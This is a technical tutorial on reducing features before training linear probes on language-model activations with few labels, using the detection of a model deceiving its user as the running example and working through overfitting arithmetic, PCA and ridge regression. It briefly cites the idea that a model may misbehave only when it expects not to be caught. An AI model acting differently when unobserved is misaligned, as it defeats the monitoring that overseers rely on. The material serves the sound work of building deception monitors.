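# Reducing the number of features before fitting probes or attributions on few labelled examples

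## Many features and few labels: the problem

Feature reduction means replacing a large set of measurements with a smaller one before fitting a statistical model. In interpretability research, the measurements are numbers read from a neural network while it processes a text, and the statistical model is usually a small classifier trained to detect a behaviour such as lying. One layer of a language model supplies thousands of these numbers, but there are often only tens of labelled examples of the behaviour. A classifier can then fit its examples perfectly and still learn nothing that generalizes to new ones. Feature reduction is a common remedy, but it can also destroy the signal or introduce a pattern that isn't in the network.

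Spending more on annotators does little to fix some label shortages. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives two reasons why verified misbehaviour may stay rare. Training may have removed most of it, or a model may misbehave only when it expects not to be caught.

### Terms

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position for one input. In Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, it has 3,584 entries. A feature is a single number read from the activations and given to a classifier as input. It can be one entry of the vector (a neuron), the activation's component along a chosen direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder.

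A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, much simpler than the language model, that researchers train without labels to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few of many learned directions. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the learned directions, using those numbers as weights. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call each learned direction a latent, to distinguish it from the concepts the language model is presumed to represent. A latent "fires" on an input when its number for that input is above zero. Their release includes an SAE with 16,384 latents for every layer of Gemma-2-9B.

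A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. One task was to predict from a headline's activation whether the newspaper had run it on the front page. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

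An attribution is a score for how much each feature contributed to an output or behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compute it from the gradient of the output, as the first-order effect of a specified change to the activation. Their opening example shows why attribution differs from association. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the latent ranked first by an association-based method to zero barely changed that probability, but setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403. Computing the gradient for a single prompt uses no labels, so it cannot overfit to them. Overfitting becomes a risk when someone compares thousands of attribution scores between a few transcripts that show a behaviour and a few that do not. The arithmetic below then applies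 to attributions as much as to probes.

Reduction comes in three kinds:

- Projection replaces the features by a few weighted combinations of all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted a logistic regression to the leading components.
- Selection keeps some features and drops the rest. In the same study the SAE probes used only the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, typically 16 or 128 of them.
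- Grouping partitions the features into categories and uses one value per category. A researcher might sort 16,384 latents into 50 clusters by the similarity of their directions and add up the activations within each cluster.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not test grouping. Lieberum and colleagues describe feature splitting, where a latent in a narrow SAE seems to break up into several more specialised latents in a wider one. One motive for grouping is that summing these latents might recover the broader concept.

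Reductions of the same kind can also differ in whether they use the labels. Principal component analysis is label-free. Ranking latents by the difference between the classes is label-using, so it selects features from the labelled sample before the probe is fitted to that same sample.

### Forty points in thousands of dimensions

Suppose a researcher has 40 transcripts of conversations with Gemma-2-9B, and the model misleads its user in 20 of them. For each transcript she records one activation of 3,584 numbers, which an SAE turns into 16,384 latents. The number of labelled examples, n, is 40. The number of original features, d, is 3,584 for the activations or 16,384 for the latents. K is the number of inputs that remain after a reduction.

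She fits a linear probe to the 3,584 numbers and it classifies all 40 transcripts correctly. That result carries no information, because the probe would also have perfectly fitted labels assigned by coin flips. A linear probe on d features has d + 1 adjustable numbers (d weights and an intercept), and the 40 transcripts impose 40 conditions on them. With n transcripts, a solution exists for any labels whenever n is at most d + 1, unless the transcripts happen to be linearly dependent in some special way.

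Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how quickly this freedom disappears as the number of inputs falls. His argument adds the points one at a time, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines it. Write S(n, K) for the number of labellings of n points that a linear probe with K inputs and an intercept can reproduce. Now add another point. Each labelling that was already separable extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the labellings that allow this number S(n, K − 1). Therefore

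S(n + 1, K) = S(n, K) + S(n, K − 1),

and, starting from the two possible labellings of a single point, this gives

S(n, K) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose K)].

The formula is easy to check for four points in a plane, where it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings put each pair of opposite corners in its own class.

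For 40 points and 10 inputs, the sum of the binomials from (39 choose 0) to (39 choose 10) is 928,495,764. Twice that, about 1.86 billion, is the number of labellings a linear probe can separate, which is 0.17% of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible labellings. A probe with ten inputs could therefore separate 40 randomly labelled transcripts perfectly about once in 600 tries. With 19 inputs and an intercept, the probe has dimension 20 and the share is exactly one half. This is an instance of the rule in the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) that a linear classifier can be expected to separate twice as many random points as it has dimensions. With 39 inputs or more, the share is 100%.

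The formula assumes points in general position, meaning no three on a line in the plane, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when this assumption fails. The formula then gives a conservative overestimate. More importantly, the reduction must not use the labels. If ten latents are picked from 16,384 because they matched the labels, Cover's formula can't treat them as just ten inputs, and 0.17% greatly understates how often such a choice would separate random labels.

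Reducing thousands of features to ten groups makes training accuracy meaningful, but reducing them to fifty does not, because fifty is still more than 39. A probe on 50 group values can reproduce every labelling of the 40 transcripts, just as a probe on 16,384 latents can.

A probe that fits its training labels perfectly also fits any that are wrong. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) studied a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on two clusters of points, with some labels replaced at random, in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They proved that training first moves the classifier towards the true boundary and later makes it reproduce every wrong label. Their theorem covers slightly fewer features than examples, so memorisation does not require d to exceed n. If two of the researcher's 40 transcripts are mislabelled, her probe will fit those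 two labels as well.

A probe on all 3,584 numbers may still work. Cover's count concerns only what a probe can fit, and a fit that penalises large weights may find one of the hyperplanes that both split the 40 points and predict well on new transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples and concluded that useful probes are possible if negatives are plentiful. Adding negatives (1,750 in a spam task, 340 in an honesty task) raised the AUC of their five best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with balanced training, though they caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. However, *Before the Choice* (2026), which used activations of 5,376 dimensions, reports that probes can overfit substantially. One of its control scores was 0.39 with about 218 training examples and reached 0.75 only with 852. Training accuracy alone cannot be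 used to distinguish a useful probe from an overfitted one.

### The best of sixteen thousand noise features

A researcher may skip the full probe and look for the single latent that best tracks the label. This search can overfit in a different way, because it always returns a best latent, even if that latent matches the few labelled examples only by chance.

The sample correlation between a pure noise feature and the label is rarely exactly zero. With 40 examples it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The largest of many such correlations is another matter. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, treats each feature, once centred and scaled, as a point on a sphere whose dimension depends on the number of examples, and the label as one more point on the same sphere. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between them.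 As more noise features land on the sphere, the nearest one comes closer to the label. For p independent noise features the largest absolute correlation is roughly

√(1 − exp(−2 ln p / n)).

With n = 40, this gives 0.62 for 16,384 features and 0.42 for 50 groups. The approximation is slightly too high at this sample size. Zhang's more precise result for the distribution of the maximum gives medians of about 0.60 and 0.39.

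| Inputs | Labellings of 40 points a linear probe can separate | Largest chance correlation (rough formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.33 |
| 19 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 25 | 97% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.42 |
| 3,584 | 100% | 0.58 |
| 16,384 | 100% | 0.62 |

In a balanced sample, a correlation of 0.60 means that the class averages lie one and a half within-class standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. On these 40 transcripts, the best of 16,384 noise latents would typically appear to detect deception that well. The conventional significance test doesn't solve the problem, because a correlation of 0.31 passes at the 5% level, and about 820 of the 16,384 noise latents would pass. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, makes this criticism of SAE research in general and compares it with genomics, where testing thousands of variables at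 once forced researchers to control the rate of false findings.

*Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) shows that the best noise feature can correlate with the response more strongly than any true feature. Suppose one latent tracks deception with a correlation of 0.5, both in the population and in the sample. We would expect about 17 noise latents to rank above it. With 50 groups instead, we would expect only 0.05 noise groups to correlate above 0.5. This is the strongest statistical argument for grouping, but it holds only if the group containing the deception latent still correlates at 0.5 after its neighbours are added in.

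The formula depends on the logarithm of p, so the chance maximum falls slowly as features are cut. Going from 16,384 features to 50 lowers it as much as keeping all 16,384 and labelling 59 more transcripts, for a total of 99. If labels are easy to get, adding more is the better option. More labels also sharpen the estimate of the real effect, which grouping features may blur.

Combining features makes the problem worse. By a rough calculation, adding together the five best noise latents, with signs flipped where needed, gives a score that correlates with the label at about 0.84. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of correlations for such best combinations and illustrate the problem with gene data from 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the refitted prediction correlated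 with the actual activity at 0.92. They argue that 0.92 should be compared with the best fit that 25 features chosen from 47,292 would reach if all of them were noise, rather than with zero.

Chance correlations arise between features as well as between features and the label. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, show that the largest correlation between any two of p noise features across n examples is roughly √(1 − exp(−4 ln p / n)), which is 0.79 for 16,384 features and 40 examples. Grouping latents by their correlations across the 40 labelled transcripts will therefore put together some unrelated latents that are strongly correlated by chance. Activations from unlabelled text avoid this problem because they are plentiful.

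All these figures assume features that are independent and roughly Gaussian. Zhang's upper bound holds for features of any distribution if the label is Gaussian, but for a yes-or-no label his result requires Gaussian features. SAE latents are neither independent nor roughly Gaussian, and most of them are zero most of the time. In the 16,384-latent SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, about 408 latents, or 2.5%, are active at an average position. At one position per transcript, the average latent is therefore active in only about one of the 40 transcripts.

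Such latents are worse because a rare one can easily look flawless by chance, even though its correlation with the label is limited. A latent that fires on m of the 40 transcripts, with m no larger than 20, cannot correlate with the label above √(m / (40 − m)), which is 0.38 for m = 5, well below the Gaussian maximum. But if a latent fires on five transcripts at random, the probability that all five are positive is (20 choose 5) / (40 choose 5), or 2.4%. Of every thousand noise latents that fire five times, about 24 therefore fire only on positives and appear to detect deception without false alarms. Four of these with no transcripts in common would cover all 20 positives. In the extreme case, a latent that fires only once identifies one transcript, and a probe with enough of these can memorize the labels one by one.

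### Chance structure and confounds

The discussion so far concerns chance structure, meaning patterns that fit the labelled sample through sampling luck and vanish on new data. A confound is a real property of the examples that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not the concept sought. Both produce a probe that scores well for the wrong reason, and papers often call both "spurious". Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, study patterns that are independent of the task, such as a random noise background around a training image, and set aside those that correlate with it. A model trained on these images can give an output related to the right label when shown only the background, because it has memorised which background came with which image. They prove that this memorisation weakens as the model generalises better.

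A confound does not weaken with more examples from the same source. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear one in a dataset of human and ChatGPT-written texts. A single latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Because this difference comes from the source and not from a small sample, it would also appear in ten thousand more texts from that source, or in a held-out test set drawn from it.

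Reducing the number of features leaves fewer chance patterns to fit, provided the features are chosen without using the labels. It does not reliably remove confounds, because they are real variation in the activations. A label-free projection keeps a confound that accounts for enough of the variance, and selecting features by class difference favours confounds. Grouping features can also strengthen a confound. For example, a category that combines all the punctuation latents can measure the final full stop more cleanly than any one of them. Dealing with a confound requires different data or a direct test, such as checking whether the probe still works on texts whose endings have been made alike.

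## Deciding whether to reduce: what it saves and what it costs

For least squares on Gaussian inputs, one formula compares the overfitting that a reduction prevents with the signal it loses. The formula gives a rough idea of how far to reduce with a given number of labels, and it predicts that reducing too little can be worse than not reducing at all.

### The error after reducing to K inputs

Suppose each of the researcher's 40 transcripts has a numerical score for how misleading the model was, instead of a yes-or-no label. The score is a weighted sum of the original features plus noise of variance σ². She replaces the features with K inputs without using the scores, then fits one weight per input by least squares. All the variables have mean zero, so she needs no intercept. Let b² be the variance of the part of the signal (the weighted sum) that no weighting of the K inputs can reproduce.

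The lost signal costs b² on every new transcript, however many labels she has. It also does damage during fitting. Because the features are Gaussian, the lost part varies independently of the K inputs and acts as extra noise, so she estimates her weights against noise of variance σ² + b². If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error of each weight is that variance divided by n − K − 1. (The factor 1/(n − K − 1) is the average diagonal entry of the inverse of XᵀX, where X is the table of n transcripts by K inputs.) Adding up the K weights gives

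excess error = b² + (σ² + b²) × K / (n − K − 1),

where "excess" means the error beyond σ², which would remain even with perfect weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove an equivalent formula and credit this case, with K at most n − 2, to Breiman and Freedman's work of 1983. Correlation between the K inputs leaves the result unchanged, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible mixing of its inputs. Correlation between the features inside a group does matter, through b².

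For example, suppose the signal and the noise each have variance 1. Keeping only two inputs loses 60% of the signal, keeping five loses 30%, keeping ten loses 15% and keeping twenty loses 5%.

| K | Lost signal b² | Error from fitting weights, n = 40 | Excess error, n = 40 | Error from fitting weights, n = 400 | Excess error, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
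| 5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | **0.49** | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.06 | **0.11** |

With 40 labels, five inputs do best. Twenty inputs keep 95% of the signal, but at that label count they do worse than always predicting the average score, which has an excess error of 1. With 400 labels, twenty inputs do best. The best number of inputs, K, rises with the number of labels. Five inputs overtake two at about 19 labels, ten overtake five at about 50, and twenty overtake ten at about 126.

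Rearranging the formula shows that adding an input lowers the expected error only if the new input explains more than 1/(n − K − 1) of the variance that the first K inputs leave unexplained, including noise. With five inputs already in use, this threshold is 2.9% for 40 labels and 0.25% for 400. The same rule applies to splitting one group of latents into two.

Like Cover's count, the formula is too optimistic if the researcher used the labels to choose the inputs. It also assumes Gaussian noise, which yes-or-no labels don't have, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a classifier, though the shape of the trade-off should.

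### The peak near K = n

As K approaches n, the error from fitting the weights rises sharply. With 40 labels, 38 inputs and no lost signal, the excess error is 38. With 39, 40 or 41 inputs, it is infinite on average. Past that point, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the error falls again as inputs are added. This rise and fall is the second half of what Belkin and others named double descent. The first descent is the ordinary gain from adding useful inputs to a small model.

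The peak has a simple cause. When K is close to n, roughly one set of weights fits the labels, and it has to be as large as the noise requires. With many more inputs, the fit can spread the noise over thousands of tiny weights. Belkin and colleagues give the error for this side as well. If the K inputs carry signal of variance s² and K is at least n + 2,

excess error = s² × (1 − n/K) + b² + (σ² + b²) × n / (K − n − 1).

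The new first term appears because n examples determine the weights along only n of the K directions, and the smallest solution sets the weights along the other directions to zero.

Even if the fifty groups in the earlier example lose no signal, fitting them on 40 transcripts gives an excess error of 0.20 + 4.44 = 4.64. That is more than four times the excess error of an unreduced fit on 3,584 features, which is 1.00, the same as always predicting the average. If the researcher fits without a penalty, she should reduce to well below n or not at all.

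These numbers assume that all features vary equally and that each carries a little of the signal. Under those assumptions, 40 labels are too few to estimate 3,584 weights well, and even the best penalty would lower the excess error only from 1.00 to about 0.99. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which both a penalty and a reduction can exploit.

Belkin and colleagues consider 100 features, 40 examples and a signal with 25 times the variance of the noise. When they add features in random order, the error is lowest with all 100, because leaving out any feature loses some of the signal. They also consider a case where the jth feature's squared weight is proportional to 1/j² and the most important features are added first. By their formula, the best number of features is then about 14, with a total error of 0.12, compared with 0.67 for all 100. Reducing to far fewer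 inputs than examples therefore helps only if those inputs hold most of the signal.

### Principal components from unlabelled data

The researcher doesn't know which order of directions is most useful, but she can collect activations from as much unlabelled text as she likes. Principal component analysis uses these activations to order directions by variance. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (Green and Romanov, 2024) recounts an old dispute over whether this order is useful for prediction. Mosteller and Tukey thought it safe to drop low-variance components because "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe answered with real datasets in which those components mattered.

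Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, work out when the bet succeeds. In their model, principal component analysis finds the K leading components of an unlabelled sample, and least squares then fits K weights on a separate labelled sample. The features vary equally in all directions except one, which has a larger variance. The true weights may or may not line up with this dominant direction, and it may differ between the unlabelled and labelled data. They let the numbers of features and examples grow together and derive the exact error of the fitted weights. It has three parts:

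- *Missing signal* is the part of the true weights that the fit cannot recover, because the projection discarded it or because there are fewer labels than components.
- *Leaked signal* is discarded signal that reappears as wrong weights on the retained components. The dominant direction causes it by making retained and discarded features vary together in the labelled data. In a model with equal variance in all directions there is no leak.
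- *Variance* comes from fitting weights against the label noise and the remaining lost signal. For K below n it is proportional to K/(n − K), which is the earlier formula for large samples. It has the same peak at K = n.

The error on new examples also includes a penalty for mistakes along the dominant direction, because new examples vary most there. In the settings examined, this penalty was small compared with the other two parts of the error. It was largest for a moderately dominant direction and smaller for a very strong one, which principal component analysis captures almost completely.

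If the true weights lie along the dominant direction, the best K depends on the numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples. When both are small, it is best to keep nearly all components, since the analysis cannot yet locate the dominant direction. With many labelled examples, there is little reason to compress. With many unlabelled but few labelled examples, it is best to compress strongly, in the extreme to a single component. Njaradi and colleagues consider this case the most typical of modern machine learning, and it is also the researcher's situation.

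By their formulas, with d features, the analysis starts to detect a direction with λ times the variance of the others once the sample exceeds d/(λ − 1)². For 3,584 features and a direction five times as variable as the rest, the threshold is 224 examples. The researcher could use unlabelled text to reach it. With her 40 transcripts alone, she could detect only a direction more than ten times as variable as the rest.

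Compression helps more when the labels are noisier and when more of the task's signal lies along the dominant direction. For example, if the squared length of the true weights equals the noise variance and a quarter of that squared length lies outside the dominant direction, dropping some components improves an unpenalised fit until there are five labels per feature, even with unlimited unlabelled text. For 3,584 features, that is about 18,000 labels.

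### Tests on Pythia

Njaradi and colleagues then tested the predictions on Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the main experiment, they took the last token's 512-entry activation from the final layer of the 70-million-parameter model. They computed principal components from up to 102,400 passages of pretraining text and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews (the SST-2 task). They varied the number of components from 2 to 512 and the number of labels from 100 to 67,349, and ran each setting with six random seeds. They used the checkpoint's training step as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data.

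With 2,000 labels, probes on the later checkpoints did best with fairly few components, as the theory predicts. With the full training set, accuracy kept rising with more components. The results were similar on nine tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks, and on a 410-million-parameter model. Replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones lowered the best number of components by 40% to 54% on average, depending on the model and the source of the components. The best number rose only on WNLI, the smallest task, which has 634 training examples.

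The best number of components also varied widely between tasks. For the smaller model and components from pretraining text, it averaged 432 of 512 on MNLI, 128 on RTE and 14 on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA has more training examples than RTE, so the number of labels does not explain why its best number was lower. Some of the low values may mean only that the probe learned little, since the procedure chose the smaller number whenever two tied.

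They also report that a tuned number of components (K) matched or beat the full activation at every label count. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose K by accuracy on the same 872 validation sentences on which they report the result. The full 512 dimensions were among the fourteen options, so the best option could hardly score below them. A researcher with 40 labels also wouldn't have 872 more for choosing K.

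### The puzzle at 100 labels

With about 100 labels, the best number of components on SST-2 was again high, even though the theory recommends strong compression when labels are scarce and unlabelled text is plentiful. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the task and the dominant directions of the pretraining text.

Weak alignment can certainly make compression harmful. But it is a property of the task and the network, so it is the same at 100 labels as at 2,000, where compression helped. In the simplest version of their model, with one dominant direction and unlimited unlabelled text, it cannot produce both results. Consider the signal outside the dominant direction:

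- At 100 labels, a fit on all 512 components recovers 100/512 of this signal and adds 100/412 of the noise variance. It can therefore beat a single component only if the outside signal exceeds 1.24 times the noise variance.
- At 2,000 labels, dropping components helps only if the outside signal is below 512/1,488, or 0.34, times the noise variance.

No single task meets both conditions. The model may be too simple, since the variance of real activations falls off gradually over many directions and the signal may be spread unevenly among them. Weak alignment could still be part of the explanation, but the current theory doesn't establish that.

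At least two other explanations are possible. Njaradi and colleagues didn't fit their probes by plain least squares. They trained them with a small penalty on the weights and stopped training early, and both make overfitting less likely when a probe uses all 512 dimensions. The best K may also be partly noise. They note that it was less stable across runs at the smallest sample sizes, and their heatmaps average it over six seeds. The candidate values were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so one large value dominates the average. If the best K is 11 for five seeds and 512 for the sixth, the average is about 95. Picking K at random would give an average of about 105.

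The SST-2 result counts against the rule that fewer labels always call for fewer components, but I don't think it shows that a researcher with few labels should keep every component.

### How many labels count as few

The number of features is a poor guide to how many labels a probe needs. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels. Public safety datasets were often too easy, and on some a probe was close to its best performance with 32 labels, so they built six harder ones. These consist of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, the truth dataset pairs a true statement about which service a man belonged to with one that names a different service.

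They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUC, which falls from 0.5 towards a floor as labels accumulate. With D labels, the probe has covered a share

D / (D + D₀)

of the distance from 0.5 to the floor, so D₀ is the number of labels that buys half of the achievable improvement. For the truth task and models from the Qwen2.5 family, D₀ was about 8,200 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for the one with 72 billion. These values are for a probe that reads every layer at every token.

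By this measure, 40 labels are few for either model. They would cover 14% of the distance on the largest model, for an AUC of about 0.56, and 0.5% on the smallest. Although the larger model has much longer activation vectors, it needs far fewer labels, probably because it represents the distinction more clearly, so less of the signal lies in directions that a small sample can't find. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw a similar, though less regular, trend in spam probes on Qwen3 models.

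The figures vary with model size and family. Wu and Wei fitted one curve to all seven Qwen2.5 models, with D₀ inversely proportional to the square root of model size. The fit implied a D₀ of about 4,800 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest. The constant of proportionality for the Qwen3.5 family was more than eight times smaller, which gives a D₀ of about 130 for its 9-billion-parameter model.

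Their comparison of two kinds of probe is more relevant to reduction. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the probe that reads everything has 100,352 weights, while a simpler one that reads the last token at one layer has 3,584. In every model family, the simpler probe needed fewer labels to approach its own best performance, but the larger probe did better when there were many labels. The probes differ in more than their number of inputs, but the worked table shows the same pattern, with fewer inputs allowing faster learning at first but less improvement later.

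### Shrinking directions instead of dropping them

The main objection to reducing at all is that a penalty on large weights deals with weak directions without discarding any. An L2 penalty, also called ridge regression, adds t times the sum of squared weights to the squared error. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, set out its effect component by component. With the error averaged over examples, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight of a component with variance v by

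v / (v + t).

Principal component regression multiplies the same weight by 1 if v is above a cut-off and by 0 otherwise. With t = 1, ridge keeps 99% of the weight on a component of variance 100, half at variance 1, and 1% at variance 0.01. The two methods therefore keep almost the same share of the weight on very strong components, and likewise on very weak ones, and differ mostly on those in between. *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) describes ridge as a "smooth relaxation" of principal component regression, but calls it a very crude approximation in many settings.

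Dhillon and colleagues proved that if the cut-off equals t, the hard cut's expected error is at most four times that of ridge. They compared the two methods one component at a time. For a retained component, ridge's error from estimating the weight is at least (v/(v + t))² of the hard cut's, which is no less than a quarter because v is at least t. For a dropped component, the hard cut loses all the signal and ridge loses at least a quarter of it, by the same arithmetic.

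No such bound holds in the other direction. In the counterexample, all the signal lies along one direction, and many weaker directions carry only noise. A ridge penalty large enough to suppress the noise in the weak directions also shrinks the useful one. If the useful direction has ten times the variance of each of 1,000 weak ones, dropping the weak directions gives an error of 1, in the example's units, while the best possible ridge penalty gives an error of about 127.

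The theorem measures error on the same inputs that the fit used, which seriously limits its relevance to probes. Green and Romanov study error on new inputs, with principal components computed from the labelled sample. When the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, these components can differ badly from the true ones. Even if a few true components contain the whole signal, it may be best to keep a few sample components, a fraction of them, or all of them. They conclude that principal component regression is worth considering as an alternative to ridge when the data have low-dimensional structure.

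If there is no such structure to exploit, ridge has the advantage. When the true weights are Gaussian and equally likely to point in any direction, ridge with the right penalty gives the best possible average prediction. Green and Romanov's best cut-off in this case is a sample variance of (d/n) × σ² divided by the squared length of the true weights. The best ridge penalty has the same value, so ridge halves the weight of a component at the cut-off, while the hard cut drops all components below it.

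Principal component regression can also shrink the weights on the components it keeps. *De-floored Principal Component Regression* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this happens when the components and the regression are fitted on the same small sample, because many weak directions together inflate the measured variance of the strong ones. Changing K, the number of components kept, doesn't correct it. For example, in a sample of 40, 3,500 directions of variance 0.01 add 35/40, or about 0.88, to every measured variance, so a useful direction whose true variance is also 0.88 gets only half its proper weight. Zhao estimates the added amount from the discarded components and subtracts it, which works when there are many weak directions and each has little variance. Learning the components from plentiful unlabelled text largely avoids the problem.

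A penalty also removes much of the benefit of compression. Belkin and colleagues cite work by Hastie and others showing that the double-descent peak disappears under the best ridge penalty. When Njaradi and colleagues added a penalty to their own model, compression helped over a smaller range of sample sizes. With a large enough penalty, it no longer helped near n = d.

The objection largely holds against principal components, which assume, as ridge does, that the signal lies in the high-variance directions. They can still outperform ridge if it helps to remove the low-variance directions more sharply, or if the components were learned from more data. Any reduction should be compared with a well-tuned penalised probe on all the features. Grouping is more likely to beat this baseline if the groups add information that the variances don't contain, such as which latents represent variants of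 one concept.

### Adding negatives

If positive examples are scarce but negatives are plentiful, the researcher can also improve the probe by adding negatives. Consider a probe based on the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation. Along any direction with variance s² within each class, the variance of this difference is

s² × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each it is 0.40 s². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20 s², the same as with ten of each. For this kind of probe, unlimited negatives are thus worth at most a doubling of a balanced sample. Probes that also learn how activations vary within a class may gain more, because negatives reveal much of that variation.

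Tyagi and Heimersheim found the gain of about 0.05 AUC with one to ten positive examples. It was 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, which they tested with Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain fell to 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty. Their linear probes read the whole activation and used an L2 penalty, so a researcher can get this improvement without reducing the number of features.

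The gain from extra negatives carried over poorly to text messages. Probes trained on email spam with one to ten positives gained 0.012 AUC there, but the share of spam they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated emails.

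## Projecting onto a few directions

The usual projection is principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Its main weakness is that deception may change the activations only slightly, so the top-ranked directions may miss it.

### The procedure

The researcher first collects unlabelled activations from the layer and position that her probe will read. General text, such as web pages, is almost unlimited, but its leading components probably reflect topic, language and format, which hardly vary among her transcripts. Her own 40 transcripts vary in the right ways but yield at most 39 components, many of them mostly noise. The best source, if she can get it, is a few thousand more unlabelled conversations of the same kind.

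The components can depend heavily on the source of the data. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, computed 64 components for questions from Twitter and another 64 for questions from Reddit. The average cosine similarity between corresponding components was close to zero, though this may be partly because similar directions appeared in a different order.

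Next she subtracts the average of each of the 3,584 entries. Without this step, the first component would mostly point towards the average activation, which is the same for every transcript. She can also divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that a single large entry doesn't dominate the components. If one entry has 100 times the standard deviation of the others, it accounts for 74% of the total variance before scaling and 0.03% after. But scaling also magnifies entries that barely vary and may contain only noise. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) both scale the entries, while Yao and colleagues only subtract the averages.

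The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these activations. The first is the direction with the most variance, and each later one has the most variance among the directions perpendicular to those before it. With the first K components as the rows of a matrix W, and μ as the average activation, an activation x becomes the K numbers

z = W(x − μ).

To choose K, she can fix a number in advance, keep enough components to reach a given share of the variance, or take the value that does best in cross-validation. Kazei keeps 16 components and Yao and colleagues keep 64. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) keeps 95% of the variance, which takes 97 to 184 components. That would be far too many for 40 labels, since a probe with 39 inputs can fit any labelling. Cross-validation, unlike a variance rule, takes the number of labels into account, but its results are noisy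 with 40 labels, so she should compare only a few values, such as 2, 5 and 10.

She then fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the K numbers. If she leaves the components with their natural variances, the penalty shrinks the contributions of low-variance components more, as in ridge regression. Rescaling them all to variance 1 removes this difference, which helps if a low-variance component helps predict the label but adds noise if none does.

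Finally, she maps the probe back to the original space. If w holds the weights on z and b is the intercept, the equivalent probe on x has weights

wₓ = Wᵀw

and intercept b − wₓ · μ, and it gives exactly the same scores. If she scaled the entries, she must also divide each weight in wₓ by that entry's standard deviation. Mapping back lets her compare probes built on different components, or add the direction to the network's activations to steer its behaviour. The mapped probe gives no weight to anything outside the K components, so the absence of a direction from it is no evidence that the network ignores that direction.

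### Variance is not relevance

Suppose deceptive and honest transcripts differ along two independent directions. The class averages are 2 apart along the first, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class, and 0.1 apart along the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first direction has about 1,000 times the variance of the second, so it becomes the first principal component. Keeping only that component gives an AUC of 0.76 and discards the second direction, which gives 0.92 on its own and 0.94 when best combined with the first.

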